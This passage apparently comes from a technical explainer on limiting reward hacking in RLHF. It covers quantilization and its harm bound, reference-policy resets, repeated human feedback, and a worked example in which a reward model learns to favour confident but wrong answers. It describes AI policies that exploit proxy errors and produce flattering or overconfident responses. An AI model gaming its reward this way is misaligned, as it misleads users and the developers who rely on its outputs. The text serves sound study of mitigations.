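A developer can also choose a limit that stays the same however much the proxy improves. One such method is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor described in a 2016 paper. The developer ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy score, keeps the top share $q$, and draws one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. With $q=0.01$, the system gives a random response from the top 1% instead of the highest-scoring one.

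No response becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. If $h(y)\ge 0$ is the harm from response $y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_q}[h(y)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[h(y)]$$

The bound holds however wrong the proxy is. Suppose the reference policy gives a dangerous response once in a million times, and the developer can accept one in 10,000. Then $q$ can be as low as 0.01. The developer needs to know the reference policy's rate of harm but nothing about the proxy, so a better proxy is no reason to lower $q$.

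The drawback is a limit on how much the system can gain from a good proxy. The next table shows the expected true value when true values are standard normal and errors are normal, as in the worked example.

| Share kept $q$ | Largest increase in expected harm | True value, 25 ratings per response | True value, unlimited biased ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.17 | 1.57 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1.78 | 2.38 |
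| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 2.24 | 3.01 |

More ratings still help when $q$ stays at 0.01, raising the true value from 1.78 to 2.38. A developer who also lowered $q$ to 0.001 would get 3.01. Keeping $q$ fixed therefore loses about a fifth of the possible value in this case, where the errors happen to be harmless.

The sacrifice is larger for tasks that the reference policy almost never gets right. If the reference policy finds a correct proof once in a billion attempts, a system with $q=0.01$ can find one at most once in 10 million. This kind of restraint is poorly suited to the discoveries that people most want from very capable systems.

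The protection also depends on the reference policy. If 5% of its responses are flattering, the bound at $q=0.01$ allows every response from the quantilized policy to be flattering. On long tasks, applying quantilization separately to each of ten steps, with $q=0.1$, can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely. Applying it once to complete plans limits the factor to 10, but the developer then has to sample and score whole plans.

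### Can repeated feedback replace a fixed limit?

Marklund and colleagues suggest that continuing to update the proxy as the agent acts could also avoid this problem. People can then correct behavior they observe, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their main theorem assumes a proxy fixed in advance, so it doesn't rule out this approach, but they haven't shown that the approach would work.

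*Llama 2* offers some practical support. Meta trained successive versions of its chatbot and gathered new comparisons of responses from old and new versions. Its researchers suggest that these updates may explain why they saw no divergence between their reward model and the more general one. That is plausible, but Meta didn't compare the procedure with training against a fixed reward model.

New comparisons extend the region where the proxy is reliable, so the policy can safely move further from the original model. This weakens the premise that harm must grow with that distance, although label error can persist from round to round.

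Replacing the reference policy without collecting new comparisons is different. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after $i$ rounds is

$$\pi_i(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,i\,\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

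A single round with a penalty of $\beta/i$ would produce this same policy, so ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ amount to one round at 0.01. A developer who tracks only the divergence from the latest reference may see a small value in every round while the policy moves steadily away from the original.

In practice, resets worked better than using a lower penalty from the start or reducing it on a matching schedule. The paper attributes this to the policy staying close to a region, found in the previous round, where the reward model is good. How a policy reaches a given distance can therefore matter as well as the distance. But if the proxy stays the same, each round aims for a policy that relies more on the proxy's errors.

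### When the simplest explanation of the labels is wrong

Even a well-chosen penalty can fail if the simplest pattern that fits the raters' comparisons isn't the one people intended. A penalty on a reward model's weights favors simple patterns, which helps when the complicated ones come from noise. But the simple pattern may be to reward answers that sound right to the rater, when people want answers that are correct.

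Suppose the better answer in every training comparison is both more accurate and more confident, and the reward model has one feature for each quality. Confidence is easier to detect, so the better answer scores 2 higher on the confidence feature but only 1 higher on the accuracy feature. A ridge penalty favors the smallest weights that fit the data, which are proportional to these differences. The weights are therefore $2t$ for confidence and $t$ for accuracy, where $t$ depends on the amount of data and the penalty strength.

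The trained model is then given two answers that each have only one of the qualities. One is confident but wrong, and scores $2\times 2t=4t$. The other is accurate but hesitant, and scores $1\times t=t$. The wrong answer scores higher at every penalty strength, because the penalty changes $t$ without changing the ranking. More comparisons of the same kind don't help either, since confidence and accuracy always go together in them. The developer needs comparisons in which the more confident answer isn't the more accurate one, or raters who can check the facts.

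Restraint on the policy can still help in this example. If the reference policy rarely sounds confident when it is wrong, keeping the new policy close to it limits how often confident wrong answers appear. This protection depends on the quality of the reference policy. A developer who relaxes the limit because the reward model predicts held-out comparisons almost perfectly would be relying on a test that does not distinguish confidence from accuracy.
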